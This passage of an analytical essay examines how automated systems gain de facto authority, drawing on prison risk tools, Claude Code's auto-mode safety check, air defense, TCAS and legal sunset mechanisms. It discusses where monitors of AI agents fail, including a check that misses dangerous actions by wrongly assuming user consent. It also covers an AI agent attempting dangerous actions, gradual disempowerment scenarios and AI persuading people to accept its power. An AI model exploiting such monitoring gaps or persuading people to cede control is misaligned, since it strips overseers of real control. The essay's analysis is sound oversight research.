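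Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (January 2024), an outside audit, found RisCanvi about as accurate as similar tools abroad, and found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full version. But on a fairly small set of data, the full version had rated as high-risk only 19% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend, largely because its cutoffs kept down the number of people wrongly labeled dangerous. Staff could not have known who would reoffend, so their 1% does not prove carelessness, but it does not prove accuracy either. The auditors also found that the code was undocumented and that any change to it depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. They recommended a report on accuracy and bias at least every six months.

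RisCanvi was still in use in February 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Staff had assessed 6,805 of Catalonia's 8,488 prisoners by the end of 2024, and the Justice Department expected to recalibrate the tool within the year.

Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) describes a table of risk factors used by Spain's national prison service. The table gives the maximum score to prisoners from outside the EU who have no ties to Spain, and it counts the absence of earlier releases against a prisoner. A prisoner kept inside partly because of his score therefore cannot build the record that would lower it. Because the tool partly produces its own evidence, its three decades of use are weaker support for it than they may seem.

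Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to rate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. The rating affects how much police protection she gets. An audit by the consultancy Eticas in 2022 and a New York Times investigation in 2024 both reported that officers accept about 95% of the ratings. Officers may raise a rating but not lower it, so they can't correct one they think is too high. The Times also reported on a judicial review of 98 killings, in which VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. Most women in the database get low ratings, so even a good tool would miss some victims, but in each of those 55 cases an officer could have raised the rating. The ministry replaced the software with a second version in 2025.

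### What a low override rate can hide

Suppose the welfare department's program produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. One officer studies every file and rejects only the 30 wrong ones. Another opens no files and rejects 30 at random to look diligent.

| Officer | Recommendations approved | Errors caught | Good recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies every file | 970 (97%) | 30 | 0 |
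| Rejects at random | 970 (97%) | About 1 | About 29 |

The second officer has a 3% chance of rejecting any given recommendation, so on average she catches 0.9 of the 30 errors. There is a 40% chance that she catches none. Her manager sees the same approval rate for both officers.

The department can tell the two officers apart only by having an expert redo the work or by seeding errors, which means placing known mistakes among the system's outputs to test whether reviewers catch them. If it plants 50 bad recommendations, the first officer should find nearly all of them and the second will find one or two. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, because even a reviewer who only skims would catch an absurd error.

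An office's overall override rate can also hide which scores workers pay attention to. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of American caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

Neither Poland nor Spain seems to have published a test with seeded errors. The best public example comes from software development.

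### Claude Code: how a habit became the default

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default before changing a file or running a command. Users could also let it work through a whole session without asking.

Experienced users automatically approved all of an agent's actions more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users.

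Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. A beginner approves each action beforehand and so has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. A welfare officer making the same change would stop opening every file and check only the ones that look odd.

The explanation is plausible, but the figures do not establish it, because people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. An interruption also does not necessarily mean that someone caught a danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People can interrupt only while they are watching, and the longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

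Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Both officers in the example above had the same approval rate, and the rate alone is just as ambiguous here, since most prompts concern harmless commands. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting a task. They still judged its work when the question was interesting and their answer would shape the result, then clicked through the dozens of small requests that followed. The 39% does not measure vigilance about safety, because users often reject a plan as a matter of taste.

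Anthropic then ran a test with a seeded error. It hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic showed the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks each risky action before Claude carries it out, and this check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

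| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the automated check had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's performance did not decline.

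This is much better evidence than an approval rate, but it has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted someone's files. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each saw only one planted command. Anthropic does not say how often they rejected harmless commands, so it is hard to tell how much of the 13.6% was judgment. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

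The automated check looks weaker on real cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when the feature was still optional, describes Anthropic's test of the check on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When it missed one, it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

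On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans a week later. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It gave three main reasons:

- People click through prompts by reflex, so the prompts protect them less than they appear to.
- In flagged sessions from May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% in auto mode.
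- Claude can work for longer without stopping, and business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more sets of code changes.

The second and third comparisons are weaker evidence than the controlled test because users had chosen their own mode. People who pick auto mode may differ from other users in skill or in the work they do.

Many users had, in effect, given up the decision about which commands to allow before Anthropic formally reassigned it. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing approvals for shell commands, most of them broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

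But long use did not turn into authority by itself, because the company made a dated, public decision and gave its reasons. The automated check runs by permission, like the welfare department's program, and the decision can be undone. A user can return to manual approval with a keystroke, and an administrator can disable auto mode for a whole organization. The software also goes back to asking after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

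Two features of the grant deserve less confidence. First, Anthropic chose the new default, not the users. People who had never set a preference were notified of the change, and many will keep the new setting simply because it is the default. Second, Anthropic's August announcement considered whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, although its earlier article had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for a person who approves every action carefully. The comparison with an average user is fair for most people, but auto mode meets that standard more easily as people pay less attention. Users who no longer see the prompts will also get little practice at judging them, so they may be less able to review actions well if they use their right to switch back.

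### Air defense and a silent norm

Militaries have much longer experience with automated recommendations. An air defense system tracks objects by radar, classifies them as friendly or hostile, ranks the threats, and either recommends firing or, in an automatic mode, fires unless someone stops it. Navies have used such weapons since around 1980 to destroy missiles that would otherwise hit within seconds.

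The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that these systems have set a "silent norm" of what counts as human control. On their account, governments create norms by negotiating them, but the engineers who design a weapon, the officers who write its procedures and the instructors who train its crew also settle what role is normal for the person at the console. If that role shrinks over decades without debate, the smaller role comes to seem appropriate and carries over to later weapons.

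Bode and Tom Watts looked for this pattern in a 2021 study of 28 air defense systems and concluded that the operator's role had often become minimal. They argued that meaningful control requires a person to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the surrounding situation, and have the time and ability to question the system's proposals. Operators often lacked one or more of these.

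In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile. Its operators formally had the power to hold fire, but they had about a minute to decide. A US Defense Department advisory board later noted that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

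The study gives better evidence of de facto control than of a norm. Accidents like the Tornado's are well known, but public sources rarely record the many occasions when a crew overrode the system. Defending against incoming missiles also requires unusual speed, so a government might accept a minimal human role there without accepting it anywhere else. The International Committee of the Red Cross drew almost the opposite lesson in 2021. It noted that militaries generally use such weapons only against military objects, in places with few civilians and under supervision, and it called for new rules to make such limits binding.

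Official positions partly support Bode and Huelss. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons but exempts several kinds, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. In 2018 China called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover a weapon that a person can switch off. Both positions leave existing air defenses in place, so practice seems to have shaped the rules. In the American case, though, the result is now written down as an exemption, which a later official can delete.

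Negotiations have not produced a stricter definition. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under a UN convention, and had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to settle on elements of a possible agreement. Its 2025 draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it is unclear whether an air defense crew with a minute to decide would meet that standard. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a clearer text.

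The United States and China have both endorsed human control in broad terms. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. These statements are compatible with the practice that Bode and Huelss describe, because an operator who watches a screen and may press a button is involved. That practice can therefore determine what "control" and "involved" mean.

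Even so, the world has not accepted minimal human control. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations on autonomous weapons, and many of them want a binding treaty. With so many states openly objecting, the practice would not meet the test for customary international law, which requires states to accept a practice as law. A stronger sign of a silent norm would be a government defending a new attack drone by arguing that its operators have as much control as a Patriot crew.

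### Überlingen: priority by explicit rule

In civil aviation, an automated system has had priority over air traffic controllers since 2003. Large passenger aircraft carry this collision-avoidance system, called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their devices exchange signals and choose opposite maneuvers, so one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the automated collision avoidance system on the two aircraft (TCAS) issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian pilots followed the controller, the cargo pilots followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

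The German investigators found that international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airline's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid, while other crews had learned to put TCAS first. Airlines had used TCAS for years by then, but that had not settled whether crews should follow it or the controller when the two disagreed. A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had already exposed the same conflict.

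The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft while the danger lasts.

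TCAS takes priority over the controller for a reason anyone can check. It coordinates two aircraft, so if one crew obeys someone else, the other crew's correct response can lead to a collision. That reason does not apply to a fraud score, since one officer's decision to open a file does not make another's dangerous. The rule also limits this priority to a single maneuver of a few seconds, and the controller takes over again when the pilot reports that the conflict has passed.

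## Could AI gain lasting authority by default?

Aviation regulators gave TCAS priority through a written rule, and only for a few seconds at a time. Some researchers expect AI to gain far wider power over the coming decades without any such rule, because institutions will gradually stop needing people.

### When institutions no longer need people

The best-known version of this argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most earlier work on catastrophic AI risk concerned deliberate misuse, or a sudden takeover by a system that had turned against its makers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence for good without any takeover, and that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. Their argument runs roughly like this:

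1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want.
2. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting. It is also because these systems run on human work. Coffee reaches the shops because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money from it, and customers can pay because they earn wages too.
3. AI will become able to do most of this work better or more cheaply. Firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't.
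4. Institutions will then have less reason to serve people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little need to keep its workers content, and a strike achieves nothing if machines can replace the strikers.
5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people.
6. Eventually people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

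Almost all of this argument concerns de facto control. It doesn't require anyone to believe that AI has a right to decide, and citizens can keep voting while officials keep signing off on decisions. Recognition comes in mainly at the fifth step, if laws and attitudes change to support replacing people. The result would resemble the welfare officer's position on a national scale, with people still holding formal authority.

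The argument depends heavily on the fourth step. Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough comparison, because their governments rely less on taxing wages. Some Gulf monarchies have used oil money to rule without giving citizens much say. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, which suggests that established institutions can survive for decades after a state's need for taxpayers declines. But every oil state still needs workers and soldiers, so none is a full test of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

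### Sahoo's model of unused judgment

Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might bypass people. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how human judgment might then weaken. In Sahoo's scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI) can match people at most mental work. Officials facing one visible crisis after another treat human deliberation as too slow and leave more decisions to AI. Experts in long-term problems then leave or move to emergency work, so fewer people can contest the next recommendation, and officials delegate even more.

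Sahoo expresses this as an equation:

*C*<sub>t+1</sub> = *C*<sub>t</sub>(1 − *δD*<sub>t</sub> − *αU*<sub>t</sub>)

*C*<sub>t</sub> is an institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations in year *t*, and *D*<sub>t</sub> is the share of decisions it makes without human deliberation. *U*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. In the baseline model, *δ* is 0.08 and *α* is 0.09, so an institution that delegates everything and never practices loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. It would have about half left after four years and 16% after ten. Sahoo estimates that it would become irrational for institutions to pay to rebuild this capacity after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions.

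There is little reason to trust these dates. The equation doesn't allow capacity to grow, although a department can hire and train people. Sahoo calls the eventual loss robust because it appears under every set of assumptions, but that result is almost inevitable when capacity can only fall or stay level. The evidence for the rates is also weak. One source for the effect of disuse is a psychology article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, whose title suggests the opposite.

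Sahoo's historical check has a similar problem. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. But the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion cannot have been 86% of it. Any decline that began in 2007 also started long before agencies delegated much to AI.

The "legitimacy paradox" doesn't depend on the equation. Sahoo argues that institutions delegate to AI partly because its decisions look more objective than an official's, and that they look most objective where people are least able to check them. If so, people would trust AI most where trusting it is most dangerous. Sahoo did not measure this, but it fits the finding that people lose trust in algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Polish counselors, who could compare a profile with the person in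 front of them, often had a low opinion of the tool. A minister who relies on AI to divide a national budget would have no such simple way to check it.

According to Sahoo, an appeals process could even make matters worse. People might see that an agency records and reviews their objections but not notice that the reviewers are also AI systems and that almost no objection succeeds. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of human control unless someone also tracks how many succeed and whether they should have.

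### Kahl's threshold

Peter Kahl gives four conditions under which a system has enough power to count as an authority, even without intentions or consciousness: someone has delegated discretion to it, it persists over time, other systems and routines depend on it, and the people it affects cannot leave. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues similarly describe some advanced AI systems as "de facto centers of power" rather than mere instruments.

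The welfare department's score clearly meets three of Kahl's conditions. It has run for years, the office has rebuilt its records around it, and claimants have no other department to go to. It has little discretion, the fourth condition, because it applies a fixed formula. An AI agent that chose which claims to investigate and how would meet all four.

Kahl's four conditions are useful because an outsider can check them without asking what anyone believes. But because they don't measure beliefs, they cannot show that a system's authority is recognized. A system could meet all four while every official resented it. The conditions are closer to a test for entrenchment, since they show where control is likely to be lasting and hard to escape.

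### Can people take the power back?

A lawyer or manager might reply that machines have only the power people lend them. Someone chose the system, connected it to the payment records and told staff to use it, and that person or a successor can reverse each step. The legal record supports this view. Australia's deeming provision gave the authority to the Secretary, and no court in the cases described earlier held that long use gave software a right. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* presents the same idea as a rule of management, that managers delegate execution but not accountability.

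Several technical proposals try to make the delegation of authority to AI explicit. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI agents need authenticated delegation, so that others can verify who authorized an agent and what it may do. Tomašev (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, proposes a framework for people and AI systems to pass tasks along a chain, with clear boundaries and intent at each step.

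Such chains can still lose information. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* warns that a digital credential may record what a system is allowed to do without recording why, or under what conditions, the permission was originally granted. Suppose the welfare department lets an agent request bank records to investigate suspected fraud. The agent passes the job to a vendor's agent, along with permission to request records, but doesn't mention that the permission is for fraud investigations. The second agent could then collect records on everyone without breaking any rule it had received.

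People who have the power to withdraw a system may also find it hard to do so. Switching costs can make withdrawal unattractive, and in another article Kahl argues that people can no longer take reversibility for granted once AI agents operate in physical systems. Competition can also discourage withdrawal, because a bank that stops using AI may lose customers to banks that continue. No bank wants to stop first, even though each is free to. A welfare department has no competitors, so this part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more convincing for companies than for public agencies.

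Even so, it matters that the power is revocable. To end the welfare department's practice, a legislature needs enough votes and people who can do the work afterwards. It does not have to overturn anyone's right or compensate the program.

### Slow adoption and working institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that events will move fast enough to overwhelm institutions. They compare AI to electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

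Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, because a new model has to become a useful product and organizations then have to change how they work. Much of what an organization knows is not written down, so a model cannot learn it by reading. Development is also slower where mistakes are dangerous. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. Where people are too slow, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build narrow automated tools and keep control of the overall system. TCAS is a good example. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

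They have since clarified and qualified this view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A rule that only an officer may suspend a payment is one such limit. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI rapidly improving itself.

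In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. They also reported that expert reviewers had rejected the papers AI agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research. Ten days later, the AI evaluator METR reported that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the agents' weakness at open-ended research may not last.

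In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel describes the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is "boring". Slow adoption would give people time to object, but it doesn't refute the argument for gradual disempowerment, because the early stages of that process would also look boring.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that whole sectors take decades to reorganize around a new technology, but a single office can stop checking a system's recommendations within months. Polish counselors were already accepting nearly every profile in their program's first six months. Electricity is a poor guide to how quickly this can happen because electric motors don't make recommendations.

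### Were institutions ever so responsive?

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that societies are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Many people would dispute this, and if ordinary people never had much control, AI cannot take much from them. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 US policy proposals with opinion surveys and concluded in 2014 that average citizens had almost no independent influence on the outcome. Other researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed about 90% of the time, so the data could not show much about who was in charge.

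Kulveit and colleagues concede in a footnote that institutions satisfy human preferences only partly, but they reasonably answer that even cruel governments have depended on people. A regime that starves its farmers and soldiers eventually falls. Governments therefore have to meet some basic needs even where elections work badly, but this pressure would disappear if machines did the farming and fighting. Unresponsive institutions could make the danger worse, because citizens who have little influence now would find it harder to stop the change.

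*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as a matter of degree. A person can lose control over one thing and keep it over another. On this definition, people could keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling every AI system. They could also lose control to quite simple software. For example, a claimant loses some control over her life when her rent money stops because of a fraud score.

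### Better decision-makers

It may also be a mistake to treat a transfer of power to AI as a loss. If a system decides better than people do, refusing to let it decide causes avoidable harm. Kapoor and colleagues want people to stay in control of AI, but they criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Most of the bail judges that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and their mistakes harmed defendants. A legislature could test a system, publish the results and openly give it a defined job, which would be more honest than having an officer sign letters she has not considered.

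This is a strong argument for narrow jobs with measurable results, because people can agree much more easily on whether a car has crashed than on whether a budget is fair. Sahoo adds that a system given its goals in 2026 might still pursue them in 2050, when people want something else and are out of practice at arguing about it. Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of being in control, so people would lose control if they could not revise the transfer, even if every decision were excellent.

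Even people who consider AI a normal technology are uncertain how far such transfers might go. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets an interview with Narayanan as describing a future in which chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. That would be a large shift in de facto control, but if a board formally approved it, the authority would come from the board's decision and not from the passage of time.

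### Decades of law, months of progress

METR tracks AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

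Recognition through long use has been far slower. An English squatter traditionally needed twelve years to gain title to land, which would be forty doublings at METR's rate. Moody's had graded bonds for 22 years before a regulator gave bond ratings legal consequences, and the Supreme Court gave weight to recess appointments that the Senate had left unchallenged for three-quarters of a century. Nobody knows whether METR's trend will last a few more years. The trend also measures what models can do in tests, whereas recognition depends on what institutions let them do. A better comparison would use the rate at which offices hand new kinds of decisions to AI, but that rate is much harder to measure.

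Rapid change makes it harder for a practice to become established. Suppose that over three years the welfare department replaces a score with a chatbot that drafts decisions, then replaces the chatbot with an agent that suspends payments itself. No arrangement would last long enough to resemble a custom. Staff might still accept that "the system decides", much as citizens accept the office of mayor while the mayors change. Recognition can also come without long use. Australia's Parliament gave a program's decisions legal force with one clause, and Anthropic gave users a week's notice before making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

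Objections usually take longer, because someone has to learn that a system is involved, find its errors and bring a complaint to a body that can act. Robodebt ran for about four years before the government conceded. If the department replaces its software every year, it can answer each complaint by saying that the faulty version is gone. Rohde (2026) argues in *Delegation Without Living Governance* that setting rules in advance and assigning blame afterwards no longer works when AI agents exercise judgment at machine speed.

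AI could speed up objections as well. An auditor with a good model could compare thousands of suspended claims in an afternoon and find that the program misreads the files of people just out of hospital. But she would need access to records that the department controls.

Speed probably does more to hinder timely objection than to prevent recognition of authority. A legislature can forbid a practice as quickly as it can approve one, but someone must first find a reason to forbid it.

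### Where the predictions differ

The two sides expect different things to happen, and researchers could look for most of them now.

| What to watch | Would support gradual disempowerment | Would support its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that fail an audit | Agencies increasingly keep them because no staff could replace them | Agencies withdraw or repair them, as Poland withdrew its profiling program |
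| Reviewers' success at catching seeded errors | It falls over several years and nobody pays for retraining | It holds steady or rises as supervising AI becomes a skilled job |
| Appeals | People who were wronged appeal less often and rarely win | People who were wronged usually find out, appeal and win |
| Workers' share of national income | It falls far below its usual level, and governments then pay less attention to voters | It stays near that level, or falls without any change in how governments treat voters |
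| Officials' reasons for following a system | They say that it has always made these decisions | They cite a statute, a contract or a recent test |

In the United States, workers' share of income has been about 60% for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a lasting fall would be easy to notice. The effect on governments would be much harder to measure, because voters' influence changes for many other reasons.

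Only the last row is direct evidence about recognition. The other rows could all support Kulveit and colleagues even if officials still regarded AI as a tool they were free to discard. The evidence may also differ between sectors. For example, competing firms may be unable to withdraw AI while public agencies still can.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, an AI system could help produce the acceptance that seems to justify its power. Silence or even open agreement would then be much weaker evidence that people had freely accepted that power.

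## How institutions have stopped long use from becoming a right

If others can take silence for acceptance, anyone who wants to keep a power has a reason to speak up or use it from time to time. This reassertion shows that people with formal authority still hold it and can use it. Landowners, legislatures, navies and airlines have all made reassertion routine. Some of these routines clearly protect the power, some are close to ceremony, and several have never been properly tested.

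### Interrupting a claim

In England and Wales, the public can gain a right of way over a path by walking it for 20 years, unless there is enough evidence that the owner did not intend to dedicate it to public use. A locked gate or a sign can provide that evidence, but Leicestershire County Council's *Highway statements and declarations* warns that these can be hard to keep in place.

Section 31(6) of the Highways Act 1980 lets a landowner stop long public use of a path from becoming a right of way by filing documents with the council. The owner first deposits a map and a statement of which paths he accepts as public. Within 20 years, and at least every 20 years after that, he must lodge a declaration that he has dedicated no others. Walsall Council (2022) explains that walking between the deposit and the declaration does not count toward a new right. For deposits made before October 2013,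 the limit was ten years.

Suppose people started walking along a farm track in 2010. If the farmer makes his deposit in 2025, the walkers have only 15 years of use and gain no right. If he waits until 2031, he is too late, because a deposit does not undo a right already established by 20 years of use, according to Durham County Council's *Apply as a landowner to acknowledge a right of way*.

These declarations work because a statute makes them sufficient evidence of the owner's intention unless someone proves otherwise (*Part III Creation of Highways*). An owner who misses the deadline loses this protection.

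Other private records may not help an owner. In *Godmanchester Town Council* (2007), the owners relied on a clause in a farm tenancy and a letter to a planning official, which walkers would never have seen. The House of Lords held that an owner must show his intention in a way that people using the path could notice. A deposit is an exception, but walkers can still find out about it because, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the council adds each deposit to its register and notices go up on the property.

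The owners of Rockefeller Plaza, a private street in Manhattan, have traditionally closed it for one day a year to show that people walk there only by permission. The street is still private, but that does not prove the closures were necessary. New York City's zoning rules for Columbia University's Manhattanville campus use the same idea, allowing the owners to close open areas there on one weekend day each January "to preserve the private ownership". Few people will notice a closure on a winter weekend, but unlike a form, it shows that the owners can still keep the public out.

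Some coastal states require foreign warships to ask permission before they pass through territorial waters, and others claim whole gulfs as their own. Since 1979, American diplomats have protested against claims that the United States considers unlawful, and American ships and aircraft have deliberately ignored those claims. The Department of War's *Annual Freedom of Navigation Report* for fiscal year 2025 lists challenges to 32 claims by 17 claimants, including China, India and Iran. The stated aim of these challenges is to prevent the erosion of navigation rights "through acquiescence over time".

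The operations have not made every claimant back down. Four of the claims on the United States' annual public list of challenges date from the 1970s, including Libya's to the Gulf of Sidra. But a persistent objector does not have to convince anyone, and the list is good evidence that the United States has kept objecting. Nobody can say how many of these claims would have gained legal force without the operations. A diplomatic note also counts as an objection and costs far less than sending a destroyer, though it does not show that the right is still in use.

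It is also hard to judge how much effort goes into the program. American forces challenged 37 claims in fiscal year 2021 and 22 the year after, according to the magazine Seapower. But the Department of War counts claims and does not publish the number of voyages, so the drop may not mean that the Navy sailed less. *Taking Maritime Hegemony and "Double Standards" to the Extreme*, from the Chinese research group SCSPI, accuses the United States of treating allies and non-allies differently. If true, that would be a weakness, because a claimant could reply that Washington tolerates the same rule elsewhere. However, the 2025 list includes Thailand, a US treaty ally.

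### Powers that expire

A landowner has to remember to object to stop long use from becoming a right, but in 1689 England's Parliament found a way to protect its control of the army even if it did nothing. Forces News recounts that the Bill of Rights made a standing army in peacetime unlawful without Parliament's consent. After a regiment mutinied, the first Mutiny Act let officers try soldiers for mutiny and desertion by court martial. The act lasted only about seven months, and officers would lose this power unless Parliament passed another.

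At first Parliament was willing to refuse to renew the Mutiny Act. It let the act lapse in 1698, after a war with France ended, and the next year it cut the army in England to 7,000 men against the king's wishes. Later threats to withhold renewal were less convincing. In 1784 opponents of William Pitt the Younger, then prime minister, delayed the annual bill to pressure him but soon let it pass. Parliament kept renewing military law every year, and in the 1950s it moved to a full act every five years, with a short order to continue it in each year between.

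Under the *Armed Forces Act 2021* (2021), the main statute on military discipline expires after a year unless both Houses of Parliament approve an order renewing it, and no order can extend it beyond the end of 2026. The yearly orders attract little attention. In July 2025 the House of Commons approved one without a vote, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025* (2025).

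The five-yearly bill gives Parliament more leverage because ministers need it. In October 2026 the House of Lords used the latest one to demand a minimum standard for military housing, defeating the government by 259 votes to 173, as Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* reports. A minister had told the Lords in 2025 that the existing statute would expire on December 14, 2026 (Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025)). On December 1 the two Houses were still exchanging amendments, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026). The deadline obliges ministers to bring a bill and defend it, even though Parliament is very unlikely to leave the forces without courts martial.

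The US Constitution applies the same idea to army funding, which Congress may not approve for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that this limit would force Congress to vote openly, at least once every two years, on whether to keep an army.

In 1877 Congress adjourned without funding the army. The Democratic House wanted to stop federal troops from supporting a Republican government in Louisiana, and the Senate would not agree. Soldiers kept working without pay from July until November. The next year, Congress used the army's funding bill to pass the Posse Comitatus Act, which still restricts the use of the army to enforce the law. The two-year limit on army funding later became narrower, when government lawyers advised in 1904 that it did not apply to money for weapons.

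Many legislatures now add sunset clauses to laws, so that a law ends on a fixed date unless they renew it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave investigators wider access to business records but set an expiry date. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress renewed it but ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2020 the two chambers could not agree on another renewal, and the power lapsed for most new investigations.

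An expiry date may not end an arrangement that people depend on. In 2019 Texas legislators failed to renew the state board that licenses plumbers, but the governor used his emergency powers to keep it open, citing the recovery from a hurricane two years earlier.

### Emergencies that last for decades

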